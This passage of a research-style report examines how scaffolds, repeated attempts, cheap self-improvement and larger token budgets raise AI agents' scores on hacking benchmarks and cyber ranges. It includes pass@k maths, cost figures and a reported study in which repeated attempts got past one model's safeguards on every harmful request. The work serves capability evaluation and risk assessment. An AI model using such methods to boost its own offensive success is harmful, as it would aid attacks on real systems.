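| Claude Code, set up by Palisade | 19 of 20, 21st | 5 of 62, 2,496th |
| Palisade's InterCode agent | 14 of 20, 66th | 2 of 62, 3,199th |

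Palisade had only given Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, a prompt about hacking puzzles, while CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code and also solved 19 challenges. So on the easier challenges, hundreds of hours of extra work added almost nothing except speed, which breaks ties.

CAI solved four times as many of the harder challenges as Claude Code. Petrov and Volkov blame their own setup, which wasn't built to connect to outside machines, as about two-thirds of the challenges required. A smarter model would have failed those challenges too, because it would have lacked the same access. Missing access doesn't fully explain the result, because roughly 20 challenges needed no connection and Claude Code still solved only five. Entrants could also use different models, so the placings reflect models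 as well as scaffolds.

Palisade's InterCode agent came last among the AI agents both times, even though it had solved 95% of the high-school puzzles three months earlier. Its score on that easy benchmark was a poor guide to how good the scaffold was.

Petrov and Volkov also used the second event to estimate AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. They got about one hour, measured by how long the task takes a typical human participant.

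### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

METR, a research organization that measures time horizons for general technical work, usually runs models in two scaffolds of its own. One, ReAct, is the simple loop that Palisade also used. In the other, Triframe, one agent gives advice before each step, several propose actions, and several rate the proposals. Skeptics thought these scaffolds must be worse than commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose makers have put far more work into them.

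METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such advantage. The researcher reran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often the commercial agent did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did worse, though not by a statistically significant margin. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its time horizon. Earlier checks with other Anthropic and OpenAI models hadn't shown major gains either.

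This is good evidence that a polished product wouldn't reveal much more than a plain loop. It doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant, because METR's plain loops already give the model tools, feedback and plenty of room to work. The tasks also weren't hacking tasks, and companies design their coding agents to work with a person who checks in on them. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply.

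Software engineering results fit the same pattern. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, describes steep gains from the first few components, such as a command line and a way to edit files, then a plateau where more work mostly improves safety and convenience. Its best example is mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold that fixes about 74% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems.

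The closest thing to a direct comparison of scaffolds in hacking comes from Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-range model in five scaffolds on 33 challenges from the hacking benchmark Cybench. Claude Code and Codex, neither of them built for hacking, solved 15 each. Mistral's coding agent and a new scaffold of about 1,300 lines solved 10 each. CAI, which was the best AI entrant in both of Palisade's competitions, came last with 7. Its limit of $10 and 100 turns per challenge may be part of the reason. CAI ran 386 commands in total, while Claude Code ran 8,370.

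Two years after Naptime, general coding agents beat a purpose-built security scaffold in a test that the scaffold's own makers ran. The choice of scaffold still mattered a lot, since the same model solved from 7 to 15 challenges depending on the scaffold.

Different scaffolds also solved different challenges. Four scaffolds solved 17 between them, and 19 when they ran in parallel and shared notes. Some of this may be luck, because running four scaffolds also means making four attempts. *ReCreate* (2026) reports the same pattern in programming, where five scaffolds running GPT-4o fixed 184 of 300 bugs between them and the best fixed 147 alone. An attacker can run several free scaffolds without building any, whereas a tester who reports results from one scaffold misses whatever the others would have found.

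### Do stronger models need less help?

Happe and Cito ask whether special security scaffolds are a temporary fix for models that aren't good enough yet. If so, simple scaffolds should catch up as models improve, and a toolkit one generation of models needs should become optional for the next.

There is some evidence that newer models depend less on custom toolkits. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can succeed at multistage attacks on a minority of the networks with standard open-source tools, without the custom toolkit that earlier models needed. Sonnet 4 had managed 3 of 40 without Incalmo. Most networks were still out of reach for Sonnet 4.5 without the toolkit, so it remained useful.

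Happe and Cito ran Cochise, a hacking agent with 630 lines of main code, against a practice network of Windows servers divided into three domains. They tested it with Claude Opus 4.7 and with Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model. Each model took over all three domains in three of five runs and at least one domain in every run. Comparable agents have 3 to 15 times as much main code, but Happe and Cito didn't run them on the same network. The results therefore show that 630 lines were enough to take over the whole network in most runs, but not whether Cochise matched the longer agents.

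They also found that a scaffold can be too simple for an attack that takes hours. In pilot runs, mini-SWE-agent, whose minimal design does so well on programming bugs, got an initial foothold on this network but didn't go on to a multistage attack. It has no way of managing a long history, a job that Cochise's planner handles. Happe and Cito caution that this result covers one pairing of a model and a scaffold at one moment, and they expect the necessary scaffold to keep shrinking.

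Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues assume something similar. They chose a mid-range model because they expected a leading one to solve all the easier challenges and hide the differences between scaffolds. That would shrink the differences on Cybench, but this could be simply because no easy challenges were left to solve, and harder ones might bring the differences back.

Data from outside hacking make the hypothesis that scaffolds only patch models' weaknesses look too simple. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed 18 models from leading developers on a range of programming, science and web tasks, most of them in more than one scaffold. After they accounted for the benchmark and the price of each run, the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the model did. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, switching from a general scaffold to a specialized one helped some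 models and hurt others. If scaffolds only patched weaknesses, it would be hard to explain why switching made a strong model worse, though some specialized scaffolds may simply suit the benchmark they were written for.

A better explanation is that models and scaffolds have to fit each other. In METR's preliminary data, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that a company gains a further advantage by training its model inside its own scaffold. Claude models did unusually well in Claude Code on one of the team's benchmarks, though the data can't prove the cause. The team expects scaffolds to stay important or become more so. No controlled experiment has settled the question, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) lists as an open question whether scaffold effects change predictably as models get stronger.

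GPT-5 is the model hardest to reconcile with the view that scaffolds are becoming unnecessary. On releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI described its hacking abilities as comparable to those of earlier models. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, then reported that GPT-5 had doubled the performance of the automated hacking agent that their company, XBOW, sells. They agree that GPT-5 on its own does about as well as OpenAI said.

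XBOW has an obvious interest in this result. The doubling compares XBOW's agent before and after it got GPT-5, so it isn't an elicitation gap. It does suggest that a good scaffold can expose a difference between two models that a developer's own test misses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, cites XBOW's result and Palisade's InterCode work for its statement that third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured. XBOW's result fits that description better. Palisade measured its gain against an academic benchmark's original agent, not against a test OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-4o, so its work shows how easily a test can miss ability but not that OpenAI's test did.

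## Repeated attempts and cheap self-improvement

An attacker who can't build a better scaffold can still run the same agent again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that fails a task nine times may solve it on the tenth. Testers measure the effect of repetition with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose an agent solves a particular task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails any single attempt with probability 1 − p and all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

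pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.05, one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and twenty attempts include at least one success 64% of the time.

Testers don't know p. They run the task k₀ times, count c successes and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain no success. If one of 12 runs succeeded, a third of the possible groups of four runs include it, so the estimate of pass@4 is 33%. Putting p = 1/12 straight into the earlier formula gives 29%, and that method comes out too low on average.

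When no run succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, which can be badly misleading. An agent with p = 0.05 has a 54% chance of failing all 12 runs, but an attacker who ran it 100 times on the same task would almost certainly succeed at least once.

A high pass@k helps only someone who can recognize the success. Twenty answers to a medical question are of little use if nobody can tell which one is right. An attacker usually can tell, because a successful attack gives access to an account or reveals hidden data. If one of twenty attacks works, the nineteen failures waste only computing time and don't reduce the value of the success.

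### What an average hides

A benchmark score averages over tasks with very different values of p. An agent with a 5% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half scores 2.5% on average with one attempt per task, the same as an agent with a 2.5% chance on every task. With repeated independent attempts, the first agent's score levels off at 50%, while the second's approaches 100%.

| Attempts per task | Half the tasks at 5%, half at 0% | Every task at 2.5% |
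|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 11% | 12% |
| 20 | 32% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |

The score in the middle column can never pass 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Someone who applied the formula to the 2.5% average alone would predict 40% at twenty attempts, and would be much further off at a hundred. The average doesn't show whether any tasks are out of reach, or which ones.

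Real scores have the same ambiguity. The company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 52% on challenges about evading detection. If the model had a 52% chance of solving each challenge, ten attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. If it always solved about half and never solved the rest, ten attempts would leave the score at 52%.

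Most benchmarks lie between these extremes, with a few easy tasks, many hard ones and some that are almost impossible. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as the number of attempts, k, grows. The average over all tasks falls much more slowly and often follows a power law, in which the share of unsolved tasks falls roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens when the benchmark has enough tasks with tiny success rates, and that the number of tasks with success rates near zero determines b. If b is 0.5, halving the share of unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts.

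They checked this on 128 math problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get past models' safeguards. One model, Meta's small Llama 3 8B, did not fit the pattern. It complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible tasks to slow the curve. The math should also apply to hacking, but the value of b has to be estimated from hacking data.

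An attacker with many possible targets must instead decide how to divide a fixed number of attempts among them. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proved that retrying each task until it is solved wastes effort on the hardest ones. It is better to try every task once, drop the solved ones and repeat, even when the verifier makes some mistakes. With a very large pool of tasks, each attempt under this strategy solves a new task with a probability equal to the average pass@1. For criminals who don't care which victim they reach, pass@1 may therefore be a better guide than pass@20.

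### An agent that improves itself for $36

Repeated attempts don't change the agent itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could gain by also letting the agent improve itself. The team, led from Princeton University, allowed no outside help except a signal for success or failure, and limited computing to the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centers.

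They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their main test was InterCode-CTF, the high-school puzzle set on which Palisade reached 95%. They dropped ten unsolvable puzzles and ran the agent ten times on each of the other 90 to see how hard each puzzle was. They then split the 90 into a development set of 54 for practice and a test set of 36 with a similar mix of difficulty.

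Wei and colleagues compared five ways to improve the agent. Two of them only use more computing during the attack. The attacker can make more attempts, each from a clean start, or allow more rounds, meaning more commands within one attempt. Both raised scores on InterCode-CTF and on two harder benchmarks, though each increase helped less than the one before. With more rounds, the agent often got stuck issuing the same command repeatedly. Much newer models still do this sometimes, and Anthropic lists it among the mistakes its staff saw while working with Claude Mythos 5.1, a leading 2026 model.

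The attacking model also refines its own prompt during the attack. After a failed attempt, it reads the record and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try next time. This adds only one model reply per attempt.

The other two methods take place beforehand, on the development set. For self-training, the researchers ran the agent on the 54 practice puzzles and fine-tuned the model on the 33 runs that succeeded. For workflow refinement, the model repeatedly redesigned the agent's sequence of steps, guided by the scores of its earlier designs. It found a better workflow than the original, but the scores fluctuated from one design to the next because a single score gave it little information about what to change.

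The unimproved agent scored 0.58 with one attempt of 20 rounds, solving about 21 of the 36 test puzzles. Within the eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, the best method raised the score by more than 40%, to above 0.81, or roughly 29 puzzles. Part of the gain comes from repetition, since the improved agent had many attempts.

Prompt refinement did best of the five. The budget allowed about 33 plain attempts but at most 15 refined ones, and the refined ones still solved more puzzles. Plain repetition draws from the same set of likely approaches, so p stays fixed for each task. If the agent misunderstands a puzzle in the same way on every run, p is close to zero and more attempts barely help. Advice based on the last failure changes what the agent tries, so p can rise from one attempt to the next, and the agent can solve tasks it would almost never have solved without the advice. Because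 the attempts are no longer independent, neither pass@k formula applies, so Wei and colleagues counted how many puzzles the agent had solved after each round of advice.

Self-training had a more mixed effect. A model trained for five passes over the 33 successful runs beat the original on the test puzzles at every number of attempts. Compared with the five-pass model, a model trained for ten passes did better on the practice puzzles with one attempt, but worse on both the practice and test puzzles with many. The extra training had taught it to repeat approaches that had worked, so its attempts were less varied and it rarely tried the unusual approaches that sometimes solve a hard puzzle.

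Training can raise a model's score on one attempt and lower its score on ten. Suppose a model solves each of two puzzles 40% of the time, so it scores 40% with one attempt and 99% with ten. Suppose training then raises its chance on one puzzle to 90%, because its most common approach works there, and lowers its chance on the other to zero. The model now scores 45% with one attempt but only 50% with ten, so an attacker who can try ten times would do better with the original model.

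Self-training also used most of the budget. Collecting the runs took 1.68 GPU-hours, training took 4.30 and the final test took 1.12, for a total of 7.1. The remaining compute was enough for about three attempts per puzzle. A later section covers fine-tuning on a larger scale.

The main result convincingly shows that small sums can buy large gains. The size of the gain is less certain, because each of the 36 test puzzles is worth almost three percentage points, and the study's error bars account for luck between runs but not for the choice of puzzles. The training and test puzzles also came from the same competition site, so the test doesn't show how well self-training would carry over to unfamiliar kinds of target.

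### Results with stronger models

Qwen2.5-32B-Coder came out in 2024 and is weak by current standards. A stronger model would solve many of these puzzles on its first attempt, leaving less room for improvement. A more useful test would apply the same methods to newer models on tasks that those models find hard.

The closest thing to a replication is *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four much larger open models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, on university-level puzzles (NYU-CTF), simulated break-ins (AutoPenBench) and real flaws in web software (CVE-Bench). It compared 16 plain attempts with up to 16 attempts by a system that revises the agent after failures.

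After each failure, a model summarizes the run, works out what probably went wrong and scores the run's progress. The system then edits the agent's strategy, command-line rules, output filtering and library of written know-how. It makes several revisions each time and continues from the most promising, so one bad revision can't undermine all the later attempts. The following scores are averages over the four models.

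| Benchmark | 1 plain attempt | 4 plain attempts | 16 plain attempts | Up to 16 attempts with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-CTF | 19% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| AutoPenBench | 32% | 44% | 45% | 66% |
| CVE-Bench, flaw not described | 15% | 17% | 17% | 31% |
| CVE-Bench, flaw described | 19% | 27% | 31% | 38% |
| All four | 21% | 28% | 29% | 43% |

Increasing the number of attempts from four to 16 without changing the agent added only 1.4 points on average. Revising the agent instead raised the score 13.6 points above that of the 16 attempts and used 17.5% fewer tokens. In one competition puzzle, which only 4.1% of 1,096 teams solved, the original agent missed the important clue and used its entire budget on a dead end. The fourth generation of the agent found the clue and solved the puzzle in 18 steps.

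Fan and colleagues conclude that revision solves tasks that the original agent could not solve by repetition. That is probably true of many of them, but 16 attempts can't distinguish an impossible task from a very unlikely one. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 16 about 72% of the time. The original agent might therefore have solved some of these tasks in a hundred attempts, at a much higher cost.

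Simpler ways of learning from failure gave less consistent results. Fan and colleagues also tested Kimi-K2.5 with a method that only keeps written notes on each target, which is closer to what Wei and colleagues did. Over 16 attempts, it scored higher than plain repetition on NYU-CTF (43.2% vs. 39.6%) and on the CVE-Bench tasks with no description (27.5% vs. 20.0%), but lower on AutoPenBench (54.5% vs. 60.6%, a difference of two tasks out of 33). So the finding that advice beats repetition holds up on stronger models, but only the more elaborate system beat repetition in every test.

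### Targets that remember

All of these gains depend on the attacker being able to start again. Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or work on identical copies of it. One example is a downloaded program, which behaves the same way on the thousandth attempt as on the first. A stateful target can change in response to earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block an address that sends suspicious requests.

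The study's calculations give an attacker as many attempts as the budget allows at a target that can be reset, but only one at a target that keeps state between attempts, such as a locked-down login page. The relevant score is therefore pass@k for the first kind of target and pass@1 for the second. The second kind also rules out prompt refinement, which needs a failed attempt to learn from.

Many real targets are probably somewhere in between, tolerating some failures before they react. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of locking the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

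p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and failures never lead to a lockout, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. If one failure in five leads to a lockout, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 21%, and if every failure does, it falls to 5%. Detection therefore limits the value of repetition even when it is far from perfect. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and lockouts are permanent, though a patient attacker might get around a lockout by choosing another target.

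When a target retains the effects of earlier attempts, the attacker has to improve the agent before the attack. Wei and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes study a system, build a copy and practice on it. Self-training and workflow refinement both improve the agent in advance, and they used much of the study's small compute budget. Allowing more rounds within the single attempt took less compute, but stopped helping after about 40 rounds, which took 2.53 GPU-hours.

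More recent work suggests that preparation can raise pass@1 a lot without changing the model. In *SelfOp*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had an agent practice on fewer than 200 tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software. After each batch, the same model reviewed the successes and failures and rewrote the agent's instructions. On unseen tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 49% to 67.5%. It raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 38% to 55%, which is higher than the full model scored without practice.

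The instructions also worked when the researchers swapped them between models. Those written by GPT-5.4 raised the small model to 65%, and those written by the small model raised GPT-5.4 to 62%. So one person can pay for the practice and others can reuse the result, even with a different model. Self-training produces a new model, which is harder to share than a folder of text.

An earlier version of the method did not filter the feedback, and the agent's instructions grew from about 120 words to more than 2,600. When two suggestions contradicted each other, the model adopted both 78% of the time. Ullah and colleagues fixed much of this by keeping only advice that several tasks supported and by marking whether the instructions already covered it. They also gave the model descriptions of the practice flaws and the code changes that had fixed them. Wei and colleagues had ruled out this kind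 of help, but attackers can get it because software projects routinely publish such information about old flaws.

### How many attempts system cards report

Wei and colleagues compared how some older system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, handled repeated attempts. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported pass@12, estimated from 16 runs per task. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30 attempts. The UK and US AI safety institutes used 10 attempts in their joint test of OpenAI's o1, and varied the number of rounds from 1 to 100. None of the three evaluations let the agent learn from its failures or train on its successes.

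In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each model gets five attempts at every task in ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A task counts as fully solved if any attempt gains complete control of the program. Otherwise, the score combines the partial progress from all five. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, though OpenAI suspects that the model's knowledge of old flaws inflated the score. OpenAI has also retired its own set of capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles because its models had saturated it.

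Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, had a pass@1 of 100% on the 35 Cybench challenges it was given, according to *Section 3*, a set of online notes on its system card. Extra attempts can't improve a perfect score, so the number of attempts matters only on benchmarks that are still hard.

A score based on several runs per task may be an average rather than pass@k. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, tests each Cybench challenge three times and averages the results. An agent that solves a challenge once in three runs gets a third of a point, but would get a full point under pass@k, which counts any success. A difference between the two kinds of score can therefore come from the scoring rule as well as the models.

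The most informative reports give scores for more than one value of k. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article that collects the launch figures, OpenAI did this for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so nearly a third of the tasks were much harder for it than the average task. Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so it did better in one attempt than Sol did in four.

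Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score levels off, and publish evidence that it has. This would be better than picking a number such as five or ten in advance. But the score can level off well below what a modest attacker could reach. In tests by Fan and colleagues, plain repetition raised the score only from 28% at four attempts to 29% at 16, while the same models reached 43% once the agent could learn from its mistakes. To estimate what attackers can do with targets they can reset, testers would also have to let the agent learn between attempts.

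## How scores rise with more inference compute

An attacker can let one attempt run longer instead of starting again. In the Princeton-led study, this stopped helping the 2024 model after about 40 rounds of commands. Models released since November 2025 can keep making progress for tens of millions of tokens, far longer than most published hacking tests let them run.

### Why a longer attempt helps

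A token budget allows fewer commands than its size suggests, because testers usually count everything the model reads, including the history that the scaffold resends with every command. If each command and its output add 1,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth, or about 5 million over the 100 steps. A budget of 2.5 million tokens would end that run after about 70 commands.

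An agent that mistypes a command or crashes the program it is attacking needs extra steps to notice and recover. A larger budget also lets it test more theories about where the flaw is after the first few fail. An agent that runs out of steps just before solving a puzzle scores zero, the same as one that made no progress.

Scores can rise abruptly with more compute, as an example from outside hacking shows. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it used up its tokens before it wrote anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62. The energy used per solved task also fell by a factor of at least eight, since the failed runs had used energy too.

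A long attempt also needs compaction, in which a model summarizes the older history so that everything still fits into its input. The agent can then continue almost indefinitely, though it loses any detail the summary leaves out.

### The AISI and Irregular experiment

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra, measured this effect on hacking tasks. AISI published the work in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organization ran a subset of its private tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction.

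Before then, larger budgets had mostly just raised costs. Many models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from errors and soon stopped improving. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and the older models also gained, but less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The 8% share is imprecise. It would be only about six puzzles in a suite of 71, the size of AISI's collection in a later analysis. AISI considers its samples large enough to show the effect but too small to give exact success rates. It also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, though models with the same type of scaffold differed in how much they gained.

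The long runs were cheap. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few close to $100. Testers pay much more in total because they need many tasks and several repeats. Five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 per model at AISI's average, while an attacker with one target can pay for a single attempt.

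AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it compares them over time. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that results under this limit understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. But without a limit, the best models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons.

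Some hacking tests have found smaller gains from extra compute. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget brought one model negligible gains on Cybench. Its experiments used limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, too low to catch the late solutions that AISI saw above 10 million. *Beyond Success Rate* finds that most models stop gaining on Cybench within about 50 tool calls, but that DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after more than 800. Scores on Cybench can also stop rising because a model has no challenges left to solve, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

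### From a score to a curve

A score at one budget doesn't show whether the model was still improving when the test stopped. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore treat the score as a function of tokens. For each attempt i, they record the final score s_i and the number of tokens κ_i the agent had used when it first reached that score. The attempt's score at a budget of t tokens is then

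S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The capability curve S(t) is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a puzzle. Three succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens, and two fail. Then S(t) is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million.

One set of long runs can provide the score at every smaller budget, but only if the agent behaves the same way whatever budget it expects (METR, 2026). A person with a day to finish a job works differently from a person with a week, and an agent might too. The power electronics study provides a little evidence that the expected budget matters less than the actual one. Its agent passed all four runs when it was told it had 115,000 tokens but was actually allowed 230,000.

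On AISI's hacking tasks, the curve rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a model scores S₁ at budget B₁ and gains g points per doubling, its score at budget B is

S(B) = S₁ + g × log₂(B / B₁)

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase in tokens is 4.64 doublings, so the score would rise by an average of about 5.4 points per doubling. If each doubling adds the same amount, the model would score about 10% at 4 million tokens, 17.5% at 10 million and 35% at 100 million, and it would need about 2.4 billion to reach 60%. The same 5.4-point gain takes 2 million extra tokens at the 2 million mark and 50 million extra at the 50 million mark.

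The rule can hold for only part of the curve, because in this example it gives a negative score below about 1 million tokens and would eventually pass 100%. The example is AISI's illustration of what could happen, so the 5.4 points are not a measured rate.

To test whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling before the token limit, or cap:

g_cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

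Growth is measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth below 1 counts as weak. The model in AISI's example would have growth of about 18. All ten models that AISI ran on its 71 puzzles were above 1 at 50 million tokens, so none had clearly reached its limit.

But the threshold is very low. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model passes if the last doubling adds about 0.3 percentage points. With 71 puzzles and five attempts at each, two additional successes during that doubling, out of 355 attempts, are enough. Passing shows that a curve was still rising, but perhaps only slowly.

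### The Last Ones as a test of budget

Budgets matter more in an attack on a whole network, where each step depends on earlier ones. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, AISI's 32-step corporate network, called The Last Ones, and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain, whereas getting gains from a custom scaffold does take such skill.

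Better models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Raising the budget tenfold therefore added about six steps, compared with about eight from 18 months of model progress.

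Step counts can overstate an agent's progress because the later steps take longer. The best run in the study by Folkerts and colleagues finished 22 of the 32 steps, but the study estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI has since estimated about 20 hours for the whole attack. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

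Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range The Last Ones, averaged 22 steps and was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues analyzed five models on this range and found that the newer Mythos version had leveled off near the top of the scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had leveled off because it could get no further. The other three were still improving.

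AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would therefore have recorded no complete attacks, even by the Mythos version that succeeds more often than not with 100 million. Even small groups can afford the larger limit, since McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per run.

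The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the agent loses nothing by setting off alarms, so a longer attempt costs only money. On a monitored network, a longer attempt would also give defenders more time to notice the attack.

AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with safeguards off, solved the hardest one in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, though a setup error had given the model a head start.

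### Where extra compute does little

McFadyen and colleagues also measured the effect outside hacking. They ran three generations each of Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. These were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (programming problems from real software), FrontierMath (very hard math), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and HealthBench (answers in medical conversations). Every model ran in the same simple loop with compaction and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

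They then estimated the usual range of budgets in published tests and calculated how much scores would rise if the budget increased beyond the top of that range. The budgets increased by very different factors, so the last column of this table gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
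|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | about 0.1 |

Longer attempts most clearly failed to help on HealthBench, where scores barely moved as the budget rose more than 600-fold, probably because the model has no tools and can't check its work. SWE-Bench Pro scores had nearly leveled off by 16 million tokens. TerminalBench scores also rose little, but only because the budget rose by just over a third, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

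The gains of 0.3 and 1.3 points on software tasks are compatible with the larger gain AISI later reported in a post, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper's starting budgets were higher, at 7.3 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other, and most of the improvement had already happened by then.

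The fairer starting point depends on how people usually run these tests. TerminalBench's published results have time limits instead of token limits, ranging from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours by task. McFadyen and colleagues converted the 3.3-hour limit to 7.3 million tokens and the 10-minute limit to about 930,000. The median limit is only 15 minutes, so published runs on most tasks stop much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million. The post's larger estimate of what published runs miss is therefore the more informative one.

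Readers often can't work out the budget behind a published score. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit. The humans that models are compared with often get more generous limits. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that human researchers had four times as long as the agents on PaperBench, which asks for replications of AI research papers.

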